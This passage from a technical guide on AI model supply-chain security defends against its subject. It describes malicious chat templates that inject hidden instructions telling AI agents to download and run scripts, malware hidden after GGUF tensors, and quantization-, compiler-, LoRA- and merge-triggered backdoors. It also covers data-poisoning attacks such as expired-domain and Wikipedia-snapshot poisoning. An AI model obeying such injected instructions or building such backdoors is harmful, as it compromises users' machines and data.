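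Five hours later the same account published another repository, mistral-7b-utterance, which contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The attack still worked because the malicious Python files run before the library reads any weights, and a pickle scanner had no pickle file to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

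A reviewer can catch this kind of attack by checking config.json for an `auto_map` entry, which tells the library which Python files to run. Many legitimate models have one too, so the entry is a reason to read those files but doesn't prove malice. A repository presented as a model but containing no weights is suspicious whatever its scan result. ThreatRoundup also recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would have stopped the code from sending out stolen data.

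### Instructions in the chat template

Banning pickle and custom code does not remove the chat template, which is written in the Jinja language and produces the exact text the model reads. Models in safetensors format keep the template in a separate file. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, stores it in the same file as the weights.

A malicious template can contain code meant to break out of the template engine and run commands on the server, as the one in the fake Llama repository did. The transformers library blocks this by running templates in a sandbox, but a server that uses the ordinary Jinja engine does not block it.

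A template can also do harm without escaping its sandbox, by adding text to the conversation that the user never sees but the model reads and may follow. A sandbox can't prevent this, because adding text is the template's normal job. Pillar Security (2025) described templates with hidden instructions that took effect only for certain prompts. It also found that an attacker could make a hub's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one, so reviewers should read the template in the file they will load. Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running local models. Neither treated it as a flaw in its own platform, which left users to vet the models.

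### The Malspark scan

A security researcher has since reported finding such templates in real attacks. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the Malspark website, describes a scan on 26 November 2026 of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had 2,428 downloads.

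Two of the models, both from an account called Mir2k, each had a Windows program attached after the last tensor. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of the file that the header points to, so the models loaded and answered normally. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), which summarises Düzgün's findings, the account created its repositories on 22 November with clean templates. On 26 November it replaced them with ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied the command into PowerShell, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

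The other three models, from an account called timdedid, had no hidden program. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling any AI agent able to run commands to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on any of the five. One Mir2k model had about half a megabyte of filler after the program, enough to mislead a scanner that read only the end of the file. The other held the program in compressed form, which lacked the byte patterns that antivirus programs look for. A format check finds both, because the header and the table of tensors determine where the model's data should end, and any bytes beyond that point need an explanation. The safetensors loader blocks this way of hiding a program by rejecting any file that the declared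 tensors do not fill exactly.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement because the figure counts downloads, not people. Copies of the Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November contained the program but not the template that activated it, and even the later copies did nothing until someone ran the command. The report doesn't give the number of infected computers. It also doesn't show that the hub held only five malicious models, since the scan could find only models that matched its rules.

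The findings also lack independent confirmation. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, repeats Düzgün's account, as does ThreatRoundup. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃's article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds that Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads. If so, Hugging Face presumably agreed that they were harmful, but the article quotes no statement from the company. The article also says that the Mir2k files were clean at first, whereas Düzgün found that they carried the program before the templates changed. However, Düzgün published detection rules and a hash of the Windows program, so anyone with a copy of the files can check the claim.

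Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild a GGUF file without the extra data and leave the weights unchanged, but the publisher's signature does not cover the rebuilt file. A company can also write or review its own template and configure the server to use it instead of the one in the file.

### What a clean scan means for the insurance company

If the volunteer's 4-bit model is a GGUF file, the company's pickle scanner would report no problems because the file contains no pickle instructions. It would report no problems for either of the Mir2k models for the same reason. The company needs a format check on the end of the file and an engineer to read the template.

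If the company instead converts the developer's original release, it can avoid most of these risks by accepting only safetensors files and leaving `trust_remote_code` off. If the model doesn't load that way, the engineers have to read its Python files before running them. They should also check their own adapter's folder. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of well-known language models that included a pickle file of training settings, even though the original developers had released the weights as safetensors. The server doesn't need such a file, so the engineers can delete any they find before copying the adapter to the company's registry.

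A clean result means that one version of a scanner detected nothing harmful in the files it opened. It doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights, because these scanners look for code and such a backdoor consists only of numbers. The reviewers should record the scanner's version and the hash of every file it opened. If the volunteer later uploads a GGUF file with a new template, the company will have to scan the new file.

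## Converted, quantized and adapted models

A server often loads a file that the model's developer never signed, such as the volunteer's 4-bit version in the running example. Its hash differs from that of the signed weights even if the conversion was honest. To confirm that the file came from the signed weights, a verifier has to repeat the conversion from its disclosed inputs and compare the result with the published file bit for bit. This check, called re-derivation, works only if the verifier knows every input that affects the output.

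Liu and Tsai write the conversion as a formula:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

T is the conversion and Q is the quantized file that comes out of it. For a GGUF file, the inputs are:

| Symbol | Input | What it is for a GGUF file |
|---|---|---|
| W | Source weights | A full-precision copy of the model, usually in 16 bits |
| θ | Recipe | The precision chosen for each tensor |
| C | Calibration data | An importance matrix, which holds statistics from running the model on sample text and shows which weights matter most |
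| M | Other components | The tokenizer, chat template and descriptive metadata |
| E | Build environment | The release of the conversion program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the floating-point settings |

Even W is usually a conversion. A volunteer turns the developer's safetensors files into a 16-bit GGUF file and then quantizes that file. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion to GGUF for one repository and obtained exactly the published file, but quantizing is harder to repeat.

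The common 4-bit GGUF formats divide the weights into blocks. Each block stores a small whole number, or code, for every weight, plus a shared scale. To recover a weight, the program multiplies its code by the scale (some formats also add an offset). With a scale of 0.02, code 7 stands for 0.14, and source weights of 0.137 and 0.143 both become code 7. The converter tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest rounding error. If it has an importance matrix, it counts errors in important weights more heavily.

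### What publishers disclose

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They took one file from each and searched its header, repository and model card for the inputs used to produce it. None of the 198 had a record of the build environment, so an outsider could not verify any of them from recorded inputs.

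GGUF has no field for the build environment, which partly explains this result. Nineteen model cards named the release of llama.cpp, the program publishers commonly use for these conversions, but no card named the compiler, the processor type or the relevant floating-point setting. The other inputs were easier to find. For 148 repositories, an outsider could obtain both the source weights and any calibration data, if the parent model's weights count as the source for a fine-tuned model. The number falls to 111 if the repository has to supply its own full-precision file.

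Despite the zero, some of these files can be reproduced. The researchers tried to reproduce a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories whose publisher, bartowski, had disclosed more than most: the source weights, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release. Using only the disclosed information and the standard recipe, they reproduced one of the eight files, an 8-bit one. After they supplied two settings missing from the model cards, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers.

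One missing setting was the quantization recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a fixed recipe, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. The researchers instead read each tensor's precision from the published file's header. For one small model with 23 quantized versions, they reproduced all 23 using the actual recipes, but none using the labels alone.

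The other missing setting controls how the program rounds certain calculations. On x86 the default happened to be correct, so a verifier who guessed the environment could have reproduced at least three of the 198 files in the census. On an Arm processor, the researchers had to change the default and reproduced five of the eight files. Two of the three failures were harmless, because the processors had stored blocks of zeros under different codes.

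The eighth file came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the machine it is built on. The researchers tried six configurations, and none matched the file. They also found that a verifier cannot recreate the importance matrix, so the publisher has to release it. Starting from the same sample text, they computed 186 entries, and none exactly matched the published ones. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

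All four repositories came from one publisher, and the largest model had 7 billion weights. The study did not test GPTQ or AWQ, two popular methods that quantize on a GPU, where results may be harder to reproduce exactly.

### Why floating-point settings change the file

Computers round the results of most calculations on fractions. To compute a × b + c, a processor can round the product before adding c, or it can do both operations and round once at the end. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it first gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, while rounding once at the end gives 0.0088. The compiler decides whether to combine the two operations, which is called floating-point contraction.

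Such differences are tiny, but the converter chooses each block's scale by comparing rounding errors. When two scales give nearly equal errors, a tiny difference can change which one it chooses, and some of the block's codes then change too.

Liu and Tsai confirmed an earlier report of this effect by llama.cpp contributors. A given program on a given machine produced the same file in all ten runs. Default builds on an Arm and an x86 machine produced different files for three of four formats. The fourth, an 8-bit format that involves no search for a scale, matched. Turning contraction off made all four formats match across the two machines, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this the default.

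Until it does, a mismatch may have a harmless cause, which makes tampering harder to detect. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could change about two million codes by one step each and stay within the normal variation between untampered builds. Liu and Tsai also made a smaller, targeted edit to the numbers that represent one word. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the edit. An exact match rules out tampering like this in the conversion step, but a near match does not.

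### Why the converter's signature is not enough

The developer's signature covers only W and the volunteer's covers only Q, so neither proves that the volunteer made Q from W.

Liu and Tsai propose that the person converting a model sign a manifest of the inputs: hashes of the source weights and importance matrix, the recipe, the other components and the build environment. Other people could then repeat the conversion and publish their results in a transparency log. If honest conversions always give the same file, one honest person who repeats the work is enough to expose a false claim. Users who lack the time or hardware could rely on the logged results. The manifest would not show whether the inputs were harmless. For instance, it would identify the importance matrix used, but not why that person chose it.

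If the insurance company converts the signed release itself, it knows every input because it chose them all. Repeating the conversion on a second machine, with floating-point contraction turned off, and comparing the results would also expose tampering on the first machine.

### Checking a random sample

A verifier might hope to save work by re-deriving only part of a file. Suppose the file has N units, someone has altered m of them, and the verifier checks k units at random. Each check has a chance of about 1 − m/N of landing on an unaltered unit. The chance that all k checks miss is at most (1 − m/N)^k, which is less than e^(−km/N). For a 95% chance of catching the tampering, the verifier sets this to 0.05:

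km/N = ln 20 ≈ 3, so k ≈ 3N/m

If 100 of a file's 1,000,000 units are altered, the verifier needs about 30,000 samples, or 3% of the file, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit. The verifier needs more samples when the attacker changes fewer units. If only one is altered, the verifier has to check 95% of the file for the same chance of finding it. The insurance company's model has about 117 million blocks of 256 weights, so a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered blocks would take about 3.5 million samples.

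The saving is smaller than it appears from these numbers. An ordinary hash of W covers the whole file, so the verifier has to download all the source weights to authenticate even one block. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend repeating the full conversion wherever possible.

### Source weights that turn harmful after quantization

Re-deriving a converted model from its source weights detects tampering by whoever converted it, but cannot detect that the developer prepared the source weights to become harmful after an honest conversion.

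The attack is possible because quantization rounds many different weight values to the same code. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained a model to misbehave, then trained it to behave well again while limiting each weight to changes that probably wouldn't alter its code. The finished model behaved well at full precision, but after quantization most weights rounded back to the harmful version's codes.

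The researchers tested the attack on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. One test aimed to make the model write insecure code once it was quantized. At full precision, a security scanner found no vulnerabilities in 99.9% of the attacked model's code, compared with 71.5% of the original model's. After 4-bit quantization, the attacked model's share fell to 20%. In another test, the share of answers that mentioned McDonald's rose from 0.6% to 86.9%. In both cases, the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by about one point, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the attack.

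An attacker does not need to know exactly which format a user will choose. When Egashira and colleagues targeted nine GGUF formats at once, between 11% and 44% of the quantized model's code was free of detected vulnerabilities, depending on the format. The attack transferred less reliably to other quantization methods. With GPTQ, the model still wrote insecure code but hardly ever mentioned McDonald's. Liu and Tsai did not get the published attack code to work on a much smaller model, though they describe this as a preliminary run.

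*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) lists the conditions for such an attack, including security testing at full precision and quantization after the tests are over. The insurance company can remove both conditions by testing the 4-bit file that it will serve. This is harder when a server quantizes the model while loading it, an option that *AGENTQ* (2026) describes as a single setting in common software. The company then has no 4-bit file to hash or test in advance, so it has to run the tests on a server with the same settings.

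Adding a little random noise to the source weights before quantizing them can also disrupt the attack. In tests by Egashira and colleagues, this restored the original level of code security, but the right amount of noise differed tenfold between two models, and too much damaged performance. A company that uses this defence has to record the exact noise it added, or nobody will be able to re-derive the quantized file.

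### Backdoors added by a compiler

Some organisations also compile a model, which means translating it into machine code for a particular processor. *ImpNet*, by Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor at this stage. Their compiler inserted a small calculation that checked the input for a fixed pattern and changed the output when the pattern was present. The training data and weights contained no trace of the backdoor, so inspecting them could not reveal it.

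The full paper, *ImpNet* (2022), reports that the trigger worked every time on image and text models, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The researchers examined one compiled language model with a machine-code analysis tool and found that the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line section. They concluded that a reviewer could not generally find it without already knowing the details of the attack.

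Re-derivation helps if a supplier secretly altered the compiled model and the verifier has a clean compiler. If the supplier and verifier use the same compromised compiler, both get the same backdoor and the hashes match. Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models, as well as proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify.

Even a compiler that hasn't been tampered with can activate hidden behaviour in a model. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models that behave normally before compilation and maliciously afterwards, because their makers exploited small floating-point differences that compilation introduces. As with quantization, reviewers have to test the version that will run.

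### Adapters and merged models

The insurance company will add its own adapter to the 4-bit model. A LoRA adapter leaves a large matrix of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. A LoRA with an inner dimension of 16 can adjust all of them with only 131,072 numbers, so a small adapter file can change the model's behaviour throughout.

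According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often deploy them after only a quick check. The paper shows that an attacker can reliably put a backdoor in an adapter by poisoning its training data. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies only a disguised adapter and does not know which quantization settings the victim will use. The base model and the quantization method are genuine, so every check on the base model would pass.

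Testing each part separately is not enough either. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) presents adapters that behave safely alone but make a model comply with harmful requests when someone merges a particular set of them, even if the prompt contains no special trigger. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) applies the same idea to whole models. The attacker prepares models that lose their safety training when their weights are combined, for example by averaging.

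These attacks vary in how much control the attacker needs. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an earlier method assumed the attacker had prepared every model in the merge. That is difficult when a company merges models from unrelated publishers. Such a company would be more exposed to an attack that needed only one prepared model, which is the case the paper aims to study.

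Verifying the base model and the adapter separately therefore does not verify the combination. The insurance company's approval should name the hashes of the 4-bit base and the adapter, and the strength at which the server applies the adapter. The tests should cover that exact combination. If a company approves ten adapters and lets its staff apply any set of them, it has 1,023 possible sets to test, even if each adapter is only ever applied at one strength.

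If engineers merge the adapter into the 16-bit weights and then quantize the result, they get a different model from the one a server produces by adding the adapter to 4-bit weights. The merged version is a new file with its own hash, and its record should list the base weights, the adapter, the merging method and the conversion inputs so that someone can reproduce it.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

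Many models come without such a record, or with one that may be false. For example, a publisher might claim to have trained a model from scratch when it fine-tuned someone else's. Researchers have developed statistical tests for such cases, some comparing the models' answers and others their weights.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that compares models' answers, so it works even on a model available only through an online service. The test gives the suspected descendant and the possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often both produce the same first token, or piece of text. It then repeats the comparison between the suspect and control models known to be unrelated. It reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than with any control, by a statistically significant margin.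 For example, if the suspect agreed with the possible parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and with the most similar control on 900, the gap would be far too large to be chance.

On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95% of the matches the test reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90% of the real descendants (its recall). With more prompts, the test found more descendants but also reported more false matches, because it began to pick up weak similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other, which included more specialised models.

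The largest models in these tests had 4 billion weights, so the error rates may not apply to the insurance company's 30-billion-weight model. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade detection, but someone who knew how the test worked could alter a model's answers to hide its origin.

If the weights are available, a verifier can use stronger evidence. The thousands of hidden units in a neural network's layers are in an arbitrary order. If two models are trained from different random starting points, there is no particular reason for unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning usually preserves the order. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and check whether the matched units occupy the same positions. They then calculate a p-value, the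 probability of seeing at least this much agreement if the models were independent.

A statistical test of whether two models were trained independently was run on all 210 pairs of 21 models that shared the Llama 7B architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, including a pair in which one model was a copy of the other, trained on another 750 billion tokens. The p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent, so a verifier can set a very strict threshold and still find such pairs. A threshold of 5% would wrongly flag about 7 of the 141 independent pairs.

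Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which changes the file but not the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that compares two sets of internal signals, which any such shuffle should rearrange in the same way. It still detected a related model after they retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works across different architectures and can show which layers of a small model came from a larger one. Its false-positive rate has no mathematical guarantee, but the test behaved as expected on the independent pairs.

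These tests define descent differently. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one learned by imitating the other's answers, a method called distillation. A company that wants to know whether a model inherited another's behaviour might reasonably count distillation as descent. *Stemma* (2026) presents a test based on answers and includes distillation among the changes a model may undergo. For cases where the parent is uncertain, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that returns a set of possible relatives, chosen to include all the true ones with a stated level of confidence.

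A match also does not show which model came first, whether both descend from a third, or what someone changed along the way. If the volunteer had added a backdoor to the 4-bit file, almost all its weights would still resemble the developer's, and a lineage test would correctly identify the models as related. The test is more useful to the insurance company if researchers later find a flaw in the developer's model and the company needs to know which of its other models descend from it.

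## Records of training data

A model's weights contain no list of the data used to train them. If a public dataset turns out to have been poisoned, a company usually has to rely on developers' records to find out which of its models were trained on it.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that such a record include the identity of each dataset, its version or hash, and the policy for sampling from it, along with the training code, software versions and random seeds. The developer would sign the record and tie it to the hash of the finished model, so nobody could attach it to a different one. This is a short position paper, and they had not yet tested the scheme.

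The insurance company will have to write a record for its own adapter. With invented details, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Letters from the company's claims system |
| Date of collection | 3 March 2026, for letters from 2021 to 2025 |
| Licence or permission | Company records, with the legal team's written approval |
| Filters | Removal of duplicates and letters under 50 words, leaving 100,000 of 120,000 |
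| Transformations | Conversion of scans to text; placeholders in place of customers' names |
| Mixture | 99,000 routine letters once each, 1,000 complaints ten times each |
| Hash | One hash covering the exact files that the training program reads |

The mixture matters because it cannot be determined from a hash of the files. Complaints make up 1% of the letters but about 9% of what the adapter learns from, because the training program reads each complaint ten times. If the program had read every letter once, the files and their hash would be the same, but the adapter would be different.

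The entries for filters and transformations should also name the program that applied them. If the company keeps the hash of the original export, the program's version and the hash of the result, an auditor with access to the letters can repeat the filtering and compare hashes, much as a verifier re-derives a quantized model. If an entry only mentions removing duplicates, the auditor can't tell which letters counted as duplicates.

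### One hash for a billion documents

A developer could publish a manifest with the hash of every training document. For a billion documents, the hashes alone would take up 32 GB. A Merkle tree, which Sigstore's log uses for its entries, reduces them to a single 32-byte root hash.

Suppose a dataset has four documents with hashes h1, h2, h3 and h4. The developer hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. Hashing h12 and h34 together gives the root, which the developer publishes. To prove later that the third document is in the dataset, the developer supplies h4, h12 and the document's position. The verifier hashes the document to get h3, hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34, and then hashes h12 and h34 together. If the result equals the published root, the document is in the set the developer committed to.

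Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of documents it can hold, so a proof needs about log₂ n hashes for n documents, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains. For a billion documents:

log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 29.9, so 30 hashes × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

The verifier never needs to see the other 999,999,999 documents.

The developer can include other information in each entry along with the document. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) hashes a sample's identifier and label along with its files, so changing a single label changes the root. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result differs from the signed root. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each entry also includes the document's source, its licence and a digest of the preprocessing, so a proof of inclusion covers those details.

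Training programs usually shuffle documents from several datasets together, which makes one provider's root hash awkward to check during training. *Sentry* instead attaches a hash to every data point and checks it on the GPU as the data arrives. *Sentry* reports that this was up to 180 times faster than a CPU version.

### Proving that a document is absent

A newspaper may want proof that a developer did not use one of its articles. The developer cannot prove this by showing only part of the dataset, because the article could be in the rest.

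The usual solution is to sort the entries by hash. If the article's hash starts with 7a, the developer can prove its absence by showing that an entry starting with 79 and another starting with 7c are neighbours in the tree, since the article's entry would have to lie between them. This takes two proofs of inclusion, or at most 1,920 bytes for a billion documents. The verifier also has to know that the whole tree is sorted, because a dishonest developer could otherwise store the article in the wrong place and appear to prove both its presence and its absence.

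Meiklejohn and colleagues use a tree in which an entry's value determines the only place it can occupy, so the verifier needs to check only that place. They also add protection for developers who want to keep their data secret. In a simple sorted tree, a proof reveals information about neighbouring entries, and anyone with a copy of a document can hash it and look for a match. Their version uses a secret key to place entries, in a way that outsiders can still check, and mixes a random number into each document's hash.

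Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. The researchers could not commit to more entries with the tree held entirely in memory, but thought that storing it on disk would allow billions.

A proof of absence covers only the exact bytes of the document. If the developer's web crawler saved the article with a different headline or one extra space, that copy has a different hash, and the developer can truthfully prove that the newspaper's version is absent. The proof would also miss a quotation of most of the article on another site. For the proof to be useful, both sides have to agree in advance on how to clean and divide the text before hashing it, and even then it can miss near-copies.

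### Split-view poisoning

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with captions. Distributing the images would take a lot of storage and raise privacy and copyright problems, so each user downloads them from the original websites. The maintainers look at an image when they compile the list, but a user may receive something else from the same address years later.

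Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could poison a dataset distributed as a list of image addresses. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy it. The attacker searches the list for expired domains, buys a few and puts new images at the old addresses. The list does not change, so checking its hash does not detect the new images. The researchers called this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user see different data.

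"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that in 2022 an attacker with $1,000 could have bought enough expired domains to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect.

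The attack works only on people who download the images after the purchase. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests those domains received, answering each with an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

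They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They had the original images for Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), where one domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. Their search of LAION-400M was less thorough because they had no original images to compare and examined a sample of a few thousand domains.

A dataset's maintainer can defend against this attack by publishing a hash of each image alongside its address. The user's download program hashes each file it receives and discards any that don't match. This stops the attack if the maintainer computed the hash before the attacker bought the domain, but it also discards images that changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Enforcing the hashes would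 have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them presumably harmless.

A perceptual hash would keep more of the images, since it stays the same when an image changes slightly. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on one because an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

Publishers have been uneven in providing image hashes. In a later revision of their paper, the researchers reported that six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, now came with SHA-256 hashes of their images. They had also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the most popular download program. But three large datasets published after their warning had no image hashes. Two older collections of faces had them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each collection, only one checked them. Practice may have changed since then, so a company that trains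 on a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses should look for hashes of the images, rather than of the addresses, and make sure its download program checks them. It should then keep its own copy of the downloaded data, with a root hash, because a second download may give different data.

### Bills of materials for AI

Software suppliers use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components, to find out which products contain a faulty part. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI. A CycloneDX machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) describes a model and can list its datasets as components. SPDX 3.0 has separate sets of fields, called profiles, for AI models and for datasets. The dataset profile can record how the data was collected and processed, its known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. Meiklejohn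 and colleagues suggest publishing a dataset's root hash in such a document, which would link the description to specific data.

Governments have begun to recommend keeping records of training data. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and international partners. The guidance recommends tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to verify revisions, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025). ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the guidance's three main concerns as the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift, which is a gradual change in the data a model receives.

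A year later the G7 (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, in work led jointly by the Italian and German cybersecurity agencies. *AIBOM Fields Explained*, by the software company Redwerk, lists ten fields for each dataset: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. None is specifically for collection dates, filters or mixture proportions, so two suppliers could fill in every field and still give very different amounts of detail.

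The G7 elements add to the general requirements for software bills of materials, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). CISA and its partners changed those general requirements in July 2026 with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), says the new elements include a hash for each component and a signature by the author of the bill. The G7 elements are voluntary, and SecurityWeek quotes the agencies as saying the elements "do not create requirements, standards, or legislation".

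### Public disclosure laws

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-weight models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets.

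| | EU training summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for those already on the market | January 2026, for systems released or substantially modified since 2022 |
| Sources | Names of large public datasets; the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small firms | Sources or owners of the datasets |
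| Amount of data | Broad ranges | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers |
| Dates | Period of collection | Period of collection and first use in development |
| Rights | Use of licensed data; measures to respect copyright opt-outs | Presence of copyrighted material; purchase or licensing of data |
| Processing | Measures such as removing illegal content | Cleaning and other changes, with their purpose |
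| Hashes of the data | Not required | Not required |

The EU template is more specific about web data, while California's law covers personal information and the purpose of each dataset more directly. Neither requires enough detail to show whether a particular document was in the training data. If a developer scraped ten million domains, the EU list would name one million of them, and a small newspaper missing from the list could still be among the other nine million. If the newspaper is listed, the summary still does not show which articles the developer took.

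The insurance company could use a summary to screen models. It might reject a model whose developer admits to training on customers' conversations, or ask questions when the summary contradicts the model card. But it could not verify the summary. If the summary names a public dataset, the company can download it but has no hash to confirm that the developer used the same version. Its main assurance is that a developer who publishes a false summary risks legal trouble, which is weak protection against an anonymous uploader.

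### Accurate records of bad data

As with model files, a matching hash doesn't protect against data that was already harmful when the hash was recorded. Carlini and colleagues describe a second attack that exploits this limit, targeting the copies of Wikipedia that many developers train on.

Wikipedia publishes a complete copy of its English edition twice a month. The copying programs go through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when they will reach a given page, usually to within about half an hour, and make a harmful edit just before then. Volunteers may soon remove the edit from the live page, but it stays in the copy permanently. Checking the copy's hash doesn't reveal the edit, because the published hash was computed from the copy that contains it.

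The researchers estimated, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They based the estimate on past snapshots and the speed of corrections, and ignored obstacles such as bans on the attacker's accounts. They recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release. Either change has to happen before anyone computes the hash.

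A hash also doesn't establish that the developer had the right to use the data, since a pirated e-book and a licensed one can be identical files. Every field in the record, including the licence field, is only the developer's statement. A developer can hide a dataset by leaving it out, building the Merkle tree from the rest and signing the result. Every proof of inclusion or absence will then check out against that incomplete tree. Methods such as the one in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) try to address this problem by tying the record to the training run.

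A developer that records the root hash in a public log before training begins at least can't quietly rewrite the record later, for example after a copyright claim. The insurance company can do the same for its adapter without exposing any letters if it mixes a random number into each letter's hash. If a customer later asks whether the company used a particular letter, the company can answer from a list it fixed before training.

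## Proving that a model was trained on the data claimed

A developer can publish a validly signed record of a clean dataset and a validly signed set of weights even if the weights were trained on other data. In the design of *Sentry*, for example, the dataset's provider and the model's developer each sign their own files, and neither signature links the dataset to the weights. Tan and colleagues note that developers rarely bind their claims about training to the files those claims describe. They propose a signed record that includes the hash of the finished weights, but a developer could still list a clean dataset in that record after training on something else.

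A claim can also be true but incomplete. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, gives the example of a developer who trains first on a privately scraped dataset and then on the trust's data. The developer can truthfully say the model learned from the trust's data.

Researchers have tried to verify claims about training data by re-running parts of the training, constructing cryptographic proofs, training inside trusted hardware, and testing the finished model for signs of particular data.

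### Re-running training from checkpoints

Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicts them (the loss) and adjusts the weights to reduce it:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The gradient measures how the loss changes with each weight, and the learning rate sets the size of the training step. Anyone with the old weights, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and compare the result with the developer's new weights.

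Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a procedure:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps as a checkpoint. The developer also logs the settings, which examples went into each step and the hashes of those examples.
2. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it.
3. The verifier checks that the starting weights were random. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
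4. The verifier picks some checkpoints, repeats the k steps after each one and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

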